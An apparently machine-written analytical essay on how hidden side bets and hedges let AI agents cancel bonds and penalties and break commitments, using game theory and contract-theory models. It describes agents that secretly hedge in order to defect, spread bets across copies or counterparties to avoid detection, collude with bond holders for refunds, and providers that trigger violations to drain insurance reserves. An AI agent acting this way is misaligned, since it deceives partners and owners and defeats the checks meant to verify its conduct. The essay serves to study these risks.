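# How side bets and hedging undermine commitments between cooperating AI agents

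## What makes a commitment credible, and what a side bet is

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its owner. It can look for suppliers, negotiate, sign contracts and pay. When agents with different owners deal with each other, they face a problem that economists have long known in dealings between people. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more if only the other side kept it, so neither can safely rely on the other.

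One solution is a commitment, a step that an agent takes in advance that either fixes what it will do later or leaves it worse off if it breaks its word. The partner is the agent that receives the commitment and relies on it. A commitment is credible if the partner has good reason to expect the agent to keep it. Doing something other than what one committed to is a breach.

The partner can judge a commitment only by what it sees, but an agent that can pay and sign can usually also take positions elsewhere, such as a bet that pays out if the agreement fails. Economists have studied such positions for decades in bargaining, insurance and finance. For AI agents, there is plenty of theory but little direct evidence.

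### Two agents and a bond of 3

Suppose two retailers each run an agent, and the agents agree to swap sales figures. An agent cooperates by sending its true figures, and defects by sending worthless data while keeping whatever it receives. Both send at the same moment and will never deal again. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each gains 1. If only one defects, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Sandholm and Lesser (2001) use the same numbers in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, part of their work on contracts between automated negotiators.

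If its partner cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help, because the promise doesn't change any of the payoffs.

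A bond changes the payoffs because it is a deposit that an agent loses if it breaks its commitment. For example, each agent could deposit 3 with a neutral holder, who returns it if the agent cooperates and keeps it if the agent defects.

| One agent's choice | Its payoff if the partner cooperates | Its payoff if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, with no bond | 5 | 1 |
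| Defect and lose a bond of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Cooperation now beats defection by 1 when the partner cooperates and by 2 when the partner defects. Any bond above 2 would make cooperation the better choice in both cases, because defecting adds at most 2. Agents that keep their word get the bond back, so they lose only what the money could have earned in the meantime.

Both agents have to post one. An agent that binds itself alone will cooperate, its partner will defect and take 5, and the bound agent gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no bond at all. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, draws the same conclusion from a game of this shape: if the players move at the same time, both need a way to make enforceable promises, and if they move in turn, it is enough that the second mover has one. (In the numbers above, the second mover should put its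 bond at risk only for defecting on a partner that has already cooperated. With an unconditional bond it would cooperate even with a defector, and the first mover would take the 5.)

Schelling also describes a remedy that needs no bond. Two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other pays too, can split their gifts into many small instalments, so that neither risks more than one at a time. This works because there is always a next instalment to lose. The retailers' agents deal only once, so the credibility of their commitment depends entirely on the deposit.

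### Fixing the action or changing its payoff

Some commitments fix the action itself. An agent may hand over code that will run regardless of what its owner later wants, or place goods in escrow with a third party who releases them on set terms. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy it to do so.

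Other commitments leave the agent free to breach but change what it gains by doing so. Bonds, fines and reputation all work this way, though Schelling points out that pledging one's reputation works only if outsiders learn both what the party promised and what it then did. Escrow can be either kind of commitment. An agent that places the goods it owes in escrow secures their delivery, while an agent that places a cash deposit there can still fail to deliver and lose the deposit.

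A penalty for breach has an advantage over a commitment that cannot be broken. Sandholm and Lesser study contracts that either side may leave at any time by paying the other a penalty set in advance. The size of the penalty determines how tightly the contract binds, from not at all to completely. They prove, for their model, that such contracts can give both sides a higher expected payoff than a contract with no exit, and can make possible deals that would otherwise never happen. Circumstances can change after signing, for example when a better offer arrives or a machine breaks down, so an agent that can pay to leave will accept contracts it would otherwise have to refuse. This is a good reason to use penalties between automated agents, and people who build markets for such agents will probably keep using them.

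Penalties are also what side bets undermine. A side bet is a position outside the agreement whose payoff depends on what happens under the agreement, and the counterparty is whoever takes the other side of the bet. A hedge is a side bet that offsets an agent's loss by paying out when the loss occurs. Suppose one of the retailers' agents has posted its bond of 3 and then finds a counterparty who will pay it 3 if it defects. That payment cancels the loss of the bond, so leaving aside the price of the bet, the agent's payoffs from defecting return to 5 and 1. It again has a reason to defect, even though the full bond is still in place and its partner can verify that.

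The hedge works because the commitment was only a payoff, and another payoff can cancel it. A side bet can do much less against a commitment that fixes the action, because no amount of money will change what running code does or bring goods back out of escrow. The bet can still change what the owner wants before the commitment takes effect, and therefore which code the owner submits. It can also change how the agent uses any freedom the commitment leaves. For example, code that is certain to send a file of sales figures does not guarantee that the figures are true. An owner who stands to gain enough from failure also has a reason to look for a way to break the commitment.

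### Side bets that bind

Side bets can create commitments as well as undermine them. The most famous one in Schelling's essay commits a buyer to a maximum price. The buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, since the seller can guess that it is false. He makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,000 leaves him $4,000 ahead. At any higher price his gain before the forfeit would be less than $4,000, and the forfeit would turn it into a loss, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

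Schelling argues that bargaining strength "may depend on the power to bind oneself", so a party can gain by giving up freedom. Sandholm and Lesser give a cruder example of this, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players must each press one of two buttons, labelled "cooperate" and "defect". If they can read the labels, both defect and their combined payoff is 2. Removing the labels forces them to press at random, which raises their expected combined payoff to 4.5.

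Schelling's essay grew out of his work on foreign aid rather than nuclear deterrence. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces it to his years with the Marshall Plan and in Washington, where much of the work was negotiating with allied governments. That may explain why the essay spends so much time on how commitments can be undone. Schelling points out a weakness in the buyer's bet right after presenting it. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so almost any sum is worth taking. Once the bet is cancelled, the buyer is no longer committed, and buyer and seller are back where they started.

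The seller's deal is a side contract, meaning a binding agreement with another player or an outsider that changes what a player gains or does in the main agreement. Side contracts and side bets overlap, since an enforceable bet is also a contract. But a side contract can do things that a bet cannot, such as releasing someone from an obligation or requiring a particular move.

Schelling's diagnosis of the weakness applies to both bonds and hedges. A penalty in a contract is normally a transfer, in which one party receives what another loses, so the parties can always agree to divide the money differently. Only real costs prevent this, such as the expense of bringing everyone into one negotiation when the third party lives far away or the buyer has bet with a great many people. The commitment holds to the extent of those costs. Schelling also imagines firms that specialise in holding such claims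 and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would protect the retailers' bonds from private renegotiation, but it would not prevent a hedge, because the agent buys a hedge from somebody else and the firm need never hear of it.

The term "side bet" also has a source in sociology. Howard Becker argued in 1960 that people become committed by making side bets, which tie their outside interests to a consistent line of activity. In his account, the stake need not be money, and people often place it without deciding to, frequently by becoming members of an organisation. The website Changing Minds gives the example of someone who buys a house on the strength of a steady salary and later turns down a better-paid but riskier job. The house is an outside interest that now ties its owner to the job. According to Fontaine, economists emphasise the decision to bind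 oneself, while sociologists emphasise how social arrangements bind a person, though Schelling and Becker each drew on the other's discipline.

*Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that a 1990 meta-analysis of 50 studies found little support for Becker's theory as an explanation of why people stay in their jobs and organisations, although the analysts attributed this partly to how the studies measured commitment. The arithmetic of side bets does not depend on that result. Whether house-owners feel tied to their employers is a question about human psychology, whereas an agent that maximises its payoff will, by definition, act differently once its payoffs are different. Experiments are needed to show how closely real AI agents fit that description.

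### The sign of the bet

The buyer's wager and the hedge on a bond are both side bets, meaning positions with an outsider that depend on what the agent does under the main agreement. The wager strengthens the agent's commitment because the agent loses money if it breaches, while the hedge weakens it by paying the agent after a breach. In the retailers' game, a side bet that costs an agent 3 if it defects works as well as a bond of 3, and one that pays the agent 3 if it defects cancels such a bond.

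The same position can strengthen one commitment and weaken another. In a footnote, Schelling half-jokingly proposes that when two drivers dispute the right of way, it should go to whoever is first to be fully and visibly insured. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid a crash, so the other has to yield. The insurance makes a threat to drive on credible, but it would destroy the credibility of a promise to drive carefully. Schelling's more serious example is unions that pool their strike funds. Each union visibly has less to fear from a strike, which helps if it is threatening to strike and hurts if it has promised not to.

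The agent's behaviour depends on the total it would win or lose by defecting, across every position it holds. A partner who has checked a single stake, such as a bond of 3, knows only one part of that total and so learns little about what the agent will do.

An agent has good reason to advertise the stakes that bind it to a deal and to keep quiet about those that free it. A bet that binds the agent works only if the partner knows about it, and Schelling insists that the seller must be able to see the buyer's wager clearly. A hedge loses most of its value once the partner finds out, because the partner can then refuse the deal.

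### Why AI agents sharpen the question

People and companies hedge too, but one way software might differ is in how much of itself it can show. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible and at making commitments of the form "I will if you will". The standard illustration is a program that reads its partner's code and cooperates only if it finds an exact copy of itself. Two such programs sustain cooperation even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome known as a program equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that systems at the time lacked these abilities, and they offer their results as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve.

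A partner would need to see more than the agent's code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways that advanced AI systems might bind themselves. It argues that even if an agent rebuilds itself so that others can read every part of it, they would need a lot of effort to verify that it had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. The survey does not mention bets, but a position opened earlier in another market is such a change. A partner could read all of the agent's code and still not know about a payoff that the code responds to.

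Software agents can also deal with many parties at once. One advantage Sandholm and Lesser claim for their contracts is that an automated agent can make offers to several parties in parallel and withdraw from all but one. An agent could use the same speed to spread a hedge over many small counterparties, none of whom would see the whole hedge. Copying would make side bets even harder to detect. According to the survey, copies of agents or their components may become common, which could be useful because similar systems may find it easier to understand each other. But an owner could also have one copy sign the agreement and another place the bet. Both of these ways to hide a bet are inferred from what software can do, not from reports of agents doing it.

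Theorists often start by setting this problem aside. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, DiGiovanni lists some ways in which AIs might make their commitments checkable, including interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) and published specifications of behaviour that outsiders can audit. DiGiovanni then assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information. He grants that neither assumption will hold in practice, but does not expect relaxing them to change much about which measures against AI conflict look most promising. That may well be right, but the assumption of full credibility matters a great deal for a single agreement. If one of the retailers' agents holds a hidden bet that pays 3 if it defects, and the other has only its bond, the first ends up with 5, less the price of the bet, and the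 second with nothing.

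## How a hedge cancels a penalty, and who would sell it

How much a hidden hedge is worth depends on its price. Suppose an agent has posted the bond of 3 and then privately buys a claim that pays h if it defects, at a price of q for each unit of payout. The claim costs qh in advance, so an agent that goes on to defect comes out h(1 − q) ahead on it. Defecting on a partner that cooperates then yields

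5 − 3 + h(1 − q),

while keeping its word without a hedge yields 3. Buying the hedge and defecting is the better plan whenever

h(1 − q) > 1.

The 1 is the margin by which the bond deters. A hedge only has to make up that margin, not the whole bond.

At a price of 0.1, a claim that pays 2 costs 0.2, and the agent ends up with 3.8 instead of 3. A claim paying a little over 1.11 would be enough to make the plan profitable. At a price of 1, the plan is never profitable, because the claim costs as much as it pays and the agent gets 2 from defecting however many units it buys.

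| Position | Payoff if it keeps its word | Payoff if it defects on a cooperating partner |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 3 | 2 |
| Claim of 2 at a price of 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Claim of 1.1 at a price of 0.1 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Claim of 2 at a price of 1 | 1 | 2 |

Before buying, the agent compares the right-hand column with the 3 it can get by staying unhedged and honest. Once it has bought, it can't recover the premium, so it compares the two figures in its own row, and any claim above 1 makes defecting the better choice. If it expects its partner to defect, the claim has to exceed 2. The claims in the last two rows are not worth buying as part of a plan to defect, but an agent that already holds one will defect. A partner who discovers a hedge therefore shouldn't be reassured by a high premium.

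A bigger bond forces the agent to buy a larger claim but doesn't remove the problem. With a bond of 10, the condition becomes h(1 − q) > 8, and at a price of 0.1 the agent needs a claim of about 8.9, which costs it 0.89. If somebody will sell any quantity at that price, no bond is large enough. People who design deposits usually avoid this by assuming a ceiling on what cheating can earn. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) models a protocol whose players put down deposits to produce a random value together. The model bounds the players' total payoffs, so it leaves out side bets between them on that value. The paper acknowledges that such bets would make the randomness worth more than the model allows.

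### What a seller can foresee

In the example with a price of 0.1, 1.8 of the agent's 3.8 comes from the seller. Together, the agent and the seller have 2 after a breach and would have had 3 without one, so no price for the claim can leave both of them better off.

A seller who understands this will charge the full payout or refuse to deal. A fair price is one equal to the probability that the claim pays out, and a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about its average payoff, gains nothing on average from a fair claim of any size. If the claim is large enough to cause the breach, that probability is 1, and the agent ends up with the 2 it would have had by defecting unhedged. (Risk-averse agents, and agents that buy from several sellers, are harder cases.)

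Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini (2008), in *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring*, build this kind of pricing into a model of company managers whose pay depends on how well the firm does. A manager who fully hedges that pay switches to low effort. The dealers who sell hedges know this, so they price a hedge as if low effort will follow and a bet on the manager's own firm as if high effort will. They cannot see the manager's other trades, so they rely only on the direction of this one. But they need to know that they are dealing with a manager, and Bisin and colleagues mention that managers can trade through family members' accounts. They also expect that more trading by people with unrelated motives would make the direction of a trade less informative and hedges cheaper.

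So a hedge at 0.1 needs a seller who does not foresee the breach, or one who foresees it and doesn't mind.

### Sellers who do not know, and insurers who price the average

A counterparty who doesn't know what the agent intends might sell at 0.1 because most agents keep their word. However, the agent's wish to buy suggests that it may not keep its own. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a general result of this kind, the no-trade theorem. It assumes that traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, that earlier trading has used up every mutual gain (including gains from insurance), and that traders agree on how to interpret new evidence. If some of them then receive private information, no trade can benefit anyone if it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable. The only remaining reason to trade is the hope of an advantageous bet,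 and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence against that hope.

In their worked example, two people consider a one-dollar bet. Each has private evidence that makes their own side a two-to-one favourite, so if neither thinks any further, both accept. But each can work out what evidence would make the other refuse and rule those cases out, until only one case is left in which both would accept. The odds in that case are exactly even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

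Someone selling a hedge is in a worse position than either of these bettors, because the buyer decides whether the event happens. The theorem also doesn't cover this trade, because it treats payoffs as fixed. *Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006) shows that trade can occur when an asset's value depends on what its owner does. In its example, the owner of a controlling stake in a company has seen a discouraging signal and expects only 0.75 from keeping the stake. A buyer pays 0.8 and expects at least 0.9, because the owner's willingness to sell helps the buyer choose what to do with the company. Both gain because the trade leads to a better decision. A hedge sold by a neutral party leads to a decision that lowers the combined payoff of buyer and seller by 1, so they cannot both gain this way.

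People do trade with better-informed strangers all the time. Bond and Eraslan note that most models of financial markets explain this by adding "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to information. An agent betting on its own agreement's failure could pass for one of these traders. Suppose that one agreement in twenty involves an agent secretly betting on failure, and that the rest fail 5% of the time for ordinary reasons. Just under 10% of all agreements then fail, so a seller who takes the same volume of bets on each would break even at a price of about 0.1. At that price the secretly hedged agent makes its 3.8, mostly at the expense of the other buyers. It can make this profit only while few agents do the same. If half of them did, the break-even price would be above 0.5.

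Sellers can also refuse buyers who control the event. Burger and Lynham observe in *Betting on weight loss … and losing* (2010) that professional bookmakers rarely accept such bets. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026), an overview of misconduct on exchanges for bets on future events, distinguishes the "informational risk" that a trader misuses confidential knowledge from the "structural risk" that a trader can influence the outcome. Kalshi, one of the largest of these exchanges in the US, forbids trading on any outcome the trader can directly or indirectly influence. It fined a political candidate $2,246.36 for trading on his own candidacy, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). The case appears to have come to light through videos on social media rather than through the trades themselves.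 An agent trading under another name would probably have been harder to catch.

An insurer has a different problem, since it sells to many agents and sets one price based on their average risk. Suppose 10 of 100 bonded agents intend to defect. If all 100 buy a claim that pays 2 if they defect, at a price of 0.1 per unit of payout, the insurer collects 20 and pays out 20. But the 90 that intend to keep their word have no use for the claim. If they don't buy it, the insurer collects 2 and still pays out 20, and raising the price only makes the claim less attractive to them. This is adverse selection, in which the buyers most eager for cover are those most likely to claim on it.

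Keeping the honest agents in the pool wouldn't solve the problem either, because a claim above 1 gives them a reason to defect as well. The 10% rate describes agents without cover, and the policy changes the behaviour that the insurer used to price it. (Economists call this effect moral hazard.)

### Sellers who profit from the breach

This reasoning does not apply to a seller who wants the breach to happen. Suppose a third retailer competes with the other two and gains 2 if their exchange of sales figures fails. It can give the agent a free claim that pays 1.5 on a breach. The agent then defects and gets 3.5, and the third retailer keeps 0.5 after paying the claim. The third retailer offers the claim because it expects the breach. Such a deal is possible whenever its gain exceeds 1, the amount by which the bond makes cooperating better for the agent than defecting.

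*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) studies binding offers to pay a player for choosing a particular action, including offers from outsiders to the game. In its main example, one player would normally choose "bottom" and earn 10. An offer of 2 for playing "top" makes "top" the better choice whatever the other player does. But everyone in the model sees the offer, so the other player adjusts, and the first player ends up with 6, including the payment. He would do better to pay 3 to have the offer withdrawn, so someone could extort a fee from him by threatening to make the offer.

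Secrecy seems to matter because a payment that harms its recipient when it is public can benefit the recipient when it is hidden. With the same numbers, if an outsider made the offer without the other player's knowledge, that player would not adjust, and the first player would earn 11 by playing "top".

The most likely seller may be whoever holds the bond. In the retailers' game, a supposedly neutral holder keeps the 3 if the agent defects, so it gains from defection. It could privately agree to refund 2 of the 3. The agent would then get 4 from defecting and the holder would keep 1, leaving both better off than if the agent had kept its word.

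Economists met this problem in the theory of teams. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a team whose members share all of its output cannot get everyone to work as hard as would be best for the group. The team can solve this by having everyone lose their share whenever output falls short, but an outsider has to receive the forfeited money, because the members would be tempted to divide it among themselves. Holmström noticed that this outsider might collude with a member. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this risk helps explain why firms more often pay for supervision, even though the penalty scheme looks cheaper. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replies with a payment scheme that gives the party collecting the penalties no reason to cheat.

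More elaborate contracts help only under some conditions. *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production* (Bull, 2009) studies a main contract that depends on reports the members make after seeing how hard everyone worked. If a secret side contract can depend on the same reports, one member and the outsider can act as a single player, and Bull proves that adding the outsider then achieves nothing. Bull also discusses a 2009 model by Baliga and Sjöström in which the outsider helps because the side contract cannot depend on those reports. Contracts between software agents may be closer to Bull's case, at least on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read), where a side contract could read whatever the main contract reads.

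### When one owner runs both agents

An agent may not need to buy a hedge if its owner profits from the breach elsewhere. Suppose the defecting retailer also runs a pricing agent, which earns an extra 1.5 when the competitor is working from worthless sales figures. The first agent's breach earns the owner 2 after the loss of the bond, and the pricing agent adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5, compared with 3 from keeping the agreement. The owner pays no premium and doesn't have to persuade a suspicious seller, so adverse selection and no-trade reasoning don't apply.

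The extra money has to come from outside. If the pricing agent sold the first agent a claim of 2, the owner would only be moving money between its own agents and would still get 2 from a breach instead of 3. An internal bet could still change what the first agent does if that agent looks only at its own account, but the owner would regret it.

A provider can also recover its own bond. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that companies providing AI agents put up a reserve that pays users when an agent breaks a stated promise. They point out that a provider who finds a reliable way to trigger a violation could do so in its own sessions and collect the reserve before real users file claims. Because anyone can see when a reserve is empty, they expect the trick to work only once and to ruin the provider's reputation, but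 that would not deter a provider who was already planning to leave the business.

One response is to count everything under common control as a single position. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that an operator cannot reduce its risk charges by spreading activity over proxy agents or related companies if the contract charges for the combined total. The proof assumes that the agents and companies under common control can be identified, which is the hard part in practice.

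### Insurance against mistaken penalties

An agent can have an honest reason to want a claim that pays when it loses its bond, because whoever judges the breach can make mistakes. When Hua and colleagues tested their system on standard benchmarks, it flagged a violation in 20 of 298 runs that had none, or 6.7%. With more detailed record-keeping, it caught more real violations, but false alarms rose slightly, to 22 of 298. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the conversation. The system flagged the email because her address was not on its list of permitted recipients.

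At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent that always keeps its word loses an average of 0.2 from a bond of 3. An owner who could not easily absorb a loss of 3 would gladly pay 0.2 for full cover. But full cover also refunds the bond after a real breach, so defecting again yields 5, compared with 3 for cooperating, with the same premium deducted from both.

Partial cover is safer, but the bond only works if the cover is small. Suppose the judge catches every breach and wrongly penalises 6.7% of honest conduct. Defecting then raises the chance of a penalty by 93.3 percentage points, so the agent keeps its word only if 0.933 times the uncovered part of the bond exceeds the 2 it could gain by defecting. The cover therefore has to stay below about 0.86, compared with a limit of 1 under a perfect judge.

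Real checks also miss breaches. With the better records, Hua and colleagues' system detected 79.8% of runs with violations, and at that rate the cover would have to stay below about 0.24 for the bond to deter defection. With the original records it detected 63.6%, and a bond of 3 would not deter defection even without insurance. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from benchmark runs rather than agents with money at stake.

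An insurance policy that paid only for mistaken penalties would preserve an agent's incentive to keep its commitment. But someone would have to tell mistakes from breaches more accurately than the original judge did, and anyone who could do that might as well replace the judge in deciding who gets the bond back.

Honest agents' demand for cover also weakens the argument that nobody would sell a hedge. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem assumes that no one still needs insurance, but here the honest agents do. Their demand means that a request for cover is no longer strong evidence of bad intentions, so a market can form. An agent that plans to defect can then buy cover alongside the honest ones.

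### Betting on one's own good conduct

The reverse bet pays the agent if it keeps its word. Suppose the agent has posted no bond and faces a cooperator, so it would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. It pays 3 for a claim that returns 3 if it cooperates. Keeping its word now yields 3 − 3 + 3 = 3, and defecting yields 5 − 3 = 2, the same payoffs as with a bond of 3. Once the agent has paid for the claim, the price does not affect its choice.

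A seller with good foresight therefore makes the hedge useless, but the reverse bet still works. A seller who expects the agent to keep its word will charge the full 3 for a claim that pays 3 if it does. An agent that keeps its word gets the 3 back and loses only the use of its money in the meantime. The dealers in Bisin and colleagues' paper price a manager's bet on the firm in the same way. But the seller keeps the agent's 3 if the agent defects, so it has the same reason as the bond holder to offer a private refund.

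Burger and Lynham studied a rare market in bets of this kind, in which people wagered that they would lose weight. The bettors said they mainly wanted to motivate themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Should you bet on your own ability to lose weight?* (2010) reports that about 80% of them lost their bets, although the payoffs went as high as $7,350. The bets may have failed because people don't always choose the higher payoff, and a bookmaker can profit from customers who overestimate their own willpower. An agent that reliably chose the higher payoff would win every bet, so a bookmaker would have to charge it a fee.

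## What contract theory says about hidden hedging

An agent that buys a hedge in order to defect needs a seller who misjudges it or who wants the breach. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can pay another to act in its interest, describes how a hedge can also destroy an incentive when every seller foresees the result and none loses money. This can happen when the agent dislikes risk and its reward or penalty depends partly on luck. Removing that risk can be worth more to the agent than what it gives up by no longer having a reason to try.

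The closest formal model, in Çelen and Özertürk's *Implications of Executive Hedge Markets for Firm Value Maximization* (2006), is about company managers. Shareholders pay a manager partly in shares so that he will work harder, but he can then privately trade away what the shares earn. The paper's theorems are about this model, and applying them to AI agents relies on an analogy. The shareholders correspond to the partner, the shares to the bond, and the manager's effort to the care an agent takes over keeping its word. An example of such care is the computing time that one of the retailers' agents spends checking its sales figures before sending them.

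### How a share in the firm produces effort

In the model, the value of the firm is

y = γe + δ + noise.

Here e is the manager's effort, γ is the value each unit of effort adds, and δ is the firm's average value if he makes no effort. The noise is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². Effort costs the manager e²/2, so each further unit costs him more than the last. The shareholders can see the firm's value but not his effort, so they pay him a fixed wage t and a share s of the value.

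The manager is risk-averse. He values an uncertain income at its average minus a/2 times its variance, where a measures how much he dislikes risk. To him, the whole arrangement is worth

t + s(γe + δ) − e²/2 − (a/2)s²σ².

One more unit of effort brings him γs and costs him e, so he works up to the point where e = γs, which means a manager with no share makes no effort. Each extra unit of share adds γ units of effort, and each of those adds γ to the firm's value, so an extra unit of share raises the firm's value by γ², labeled φ in the model. The results then depend on φ, which measures how well shares work as an incentive, and aσ², which measures how unpleasant they are to hold.

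Because of the second quantity, shares are an expensive way to pay someone, since the shareholders have to compensate the manager for the risk. A share of s adds φs to the firm's value, at a cost of φs²/2 in effort and aσ²s²/2 in risk. The total is largest at

s = φ/(φ + aσ²).

If γ and σ² are both 1, then φ is 1 and effort equals the share. A manager with a = 2 gets a third of the firm, and one with a = 0.5 gets two thirds.

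### One dealer or several

After the shareholders set his pay, but before he starts work, the manager can swap the return on some of his shares for a fixed sum from a dealer. This amounts to selling them. The dealers are risk-neutral and compete with each other, so they break even on average.

Suppose first that swaps are exclusive, so a manager who signs one cannot sign another. The dealer then knows how much of the firm the manager has kept, predicts his effort from that, and pays accordingly. The manager keeps a fraction φ/(φ + aσ²) of whatever he holds, which is a third at a = 2. Shareholders who foresee this sell him the entire firm. He sells two thirds of it to the dealer, and his effort is 1/3, the same as without swaps.

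Hedging does no harm here only because the shareholders allowed for it. If they had left his share at 1/3, he would have kept only a third of that after hedging, and his effort would have fallen to 1/9. Similarly, if a partner knows that the agent can buy a limited amount of cover, the partner can ask for a larger bond. Otherwise, the partner will set the bond too low.

The outcome changes if the manager can visit a second dealer. Suppose he starts with the whole firm, a is 2, and the first dealer has bought two thirds on the assumption that he will keep the rest. Keeping a third would lead him to make an effort of 1/3, which adds 1/3 to the firm's value, so the first dealer pays a price that values the whole firm at δ + 1/3. Working while he holds that third gains the manager 1/18 after the cost of the effort, but the risk of holding it costs him 1/9. He therefore does better to sell it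 to the second dealer at a price that values the whole firm at δ, which a dealer will pay even if it expects no effort, and he stops working. The second dealer breaks even, and the first loses 2/9.

Every dealer can follow this reasoning, so none will offer more than δ, and at that price the manager still sells everything. Holding a share of r is worth φr²/2 to him through the effort it induces, and the risk reduces that value by aσ²r²/2. Both terms are proportional to r², so whichever is larger for a small share is also larger for a large one, and he sells either everything or nothing. He sells his entire stake and makes no effort if φ is less than aσ², whatever share the shareholders gave him, and sells nothing if φ is greater. At a = 0.5, a dealer would have to offer well above δ to get his shares and would then own part of a firm whose manager makes no effort. No dealer makes that offer,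 so the manager's share and effort both stay at 2/3.

So the collapse at a = 2 happens even if nobody is fooled. Each dealer sees only its own trade, but the manager's effort depends on the sum of all his trades, so no dealer can pay him for the effort he would make if he stopped selling. This hurts the manager too. If he owns the whole firm, he is better off by 1/6 with an exclusive swap than with a free choice of dealers. He would like to promise to deal with only one dealer, but he can't make the promise credible.

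### Hedges that raise effort

The manager in this model can also buy a security that tracks the noise instead of the firm's value. For instance, an oil company's profits depend partly on the oil price, which its manager does not control, and he can offset that risk by betting against the oil price. Çelen and Özertürk call such a security customised. Its quality, z, is the fraction of the noise variance it removes, so a security that removes 80% must have a correlation of about 0.89 with the noise.

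This hedge leaves the formula e = γs alone, because its payoff does not depend on effort. It does make the shares less unpleasant to hold. The shareholders can therefore give the manager more of them, and the best share rises to

s = φ/(φ + a(1 − z)σ²).

At a = 0.5 and z = 0.8, the share and the effort rise from 2/3 to about 0.91.

| What the manager can trade | Effort at a = 2 | Effort at a = 0.5 |
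|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One exclusive swap | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Non-exclusive swaps | 0 | 0.67 |
| Non-exclusive swaps and a security that removes 80% of the noise | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In the column for a = 2, the security raises the manager's effort from zero to 0.71 even though he can still sell all his shares. He no longer wants to, because the security removes most of the risk that made him sell. This works only if z exceeds 1 − φ/(aσ²), which is 0.5 here. If the security removes only 40% of the noise, he ignores it, sells his shares and makes no effort. The shareholders then do best to forbid him to trade, if they can, and build the security into his pay themselves, which would bring his effort to about 0.45.

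The retailers' agents could use something similar. Suppose the judge that decides on their bonds makes most of its mistakes when a faulty update leads it to penalise honest agents everywhere. A claim that pays out when the penalty rate among unrelated agents jumps would cover much of an honest agent's risk from such mistakes. It pays the same whether or not the agent defects, so the bond deters defection as well as before. Nobody has to sort mistaken penalties from deserved ones, which was the difficulty with insuring against mistakes directly. But the claim wouldn't cover errors that affect one agent at a time, and it only works if the agent can't influence that penalty rate.

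Even a hedge of this kind can affect which risks a manager takes. In an extension of their model, Çelen and Özertürk show that a manager with no hedge will sacrifice some of the firm's value to make his own income steadier, for example by turning down profitable but risky projects, and that a customised security reduces this loss. Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, find a worse outcome when managers can hedge against market-wide swings but not against risks specific to their own firm. Such a manager steers the firm towards the risks he can hedge. The head of a drug company might put money into selling existing drugs, whose sales rise and fall with the whole industry's, instead of into research on a new one. The two results are consistent if managers prefer risks they can hedge. An agent with the claim described above might likewise prefer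 commitments that tend to fail when everyone else's do.

### The same problem in credit and insurance

The manager's case belongs to a larger body of work on contracts when exclusivity can't be enforced. Most contract theory assumes it can be. Bisin and Guaitoli (2004), in *Moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts*, point out that enforcement requires the firm that writes the contract to see the customer's dealings with every other firm, and a court to be able to verify them.

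*Principal-Agent Contracts under the Threat of Insurance* (Tommasi and Weinschelbaum, 2004) explains why even a little outside insurance can undermine the textbook incentive contract. The employer has to pay the worker to bear risk, so the cheapest contract that induces high effort imposes only just enough risk to do so. Any outside insurance then makes low effort the better choice for the worker. In the retailers' case, the equivalent would be a bond barely above 2, which even a tiny hedge would defeat. The employer in the model responds with a harsher contract, and the cost of doing so depends on how many insurers there are. With one insurer, or a known number of them whose offers all arrive before the worker accepts any, the employer can cut pay after bad results and leave the last insurer to restore part of it, at no extra cost to the employer. If new insurers can always enter, no insurer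 is the last, so the employer has to pay more for good results and sometimes gives up on inducing high effort.

Bisin and Guaitoli's own model has many competing insurers or lenders and a choice between high and low effort, which is closer to the choice between keeping one's word and breaking it. When high effort is relatively burdensome, people choose only low effort in equilibrium. This can include people who would choose high effort both under the best exclusive contract and with no insurance, so access to the market lowers their effort.

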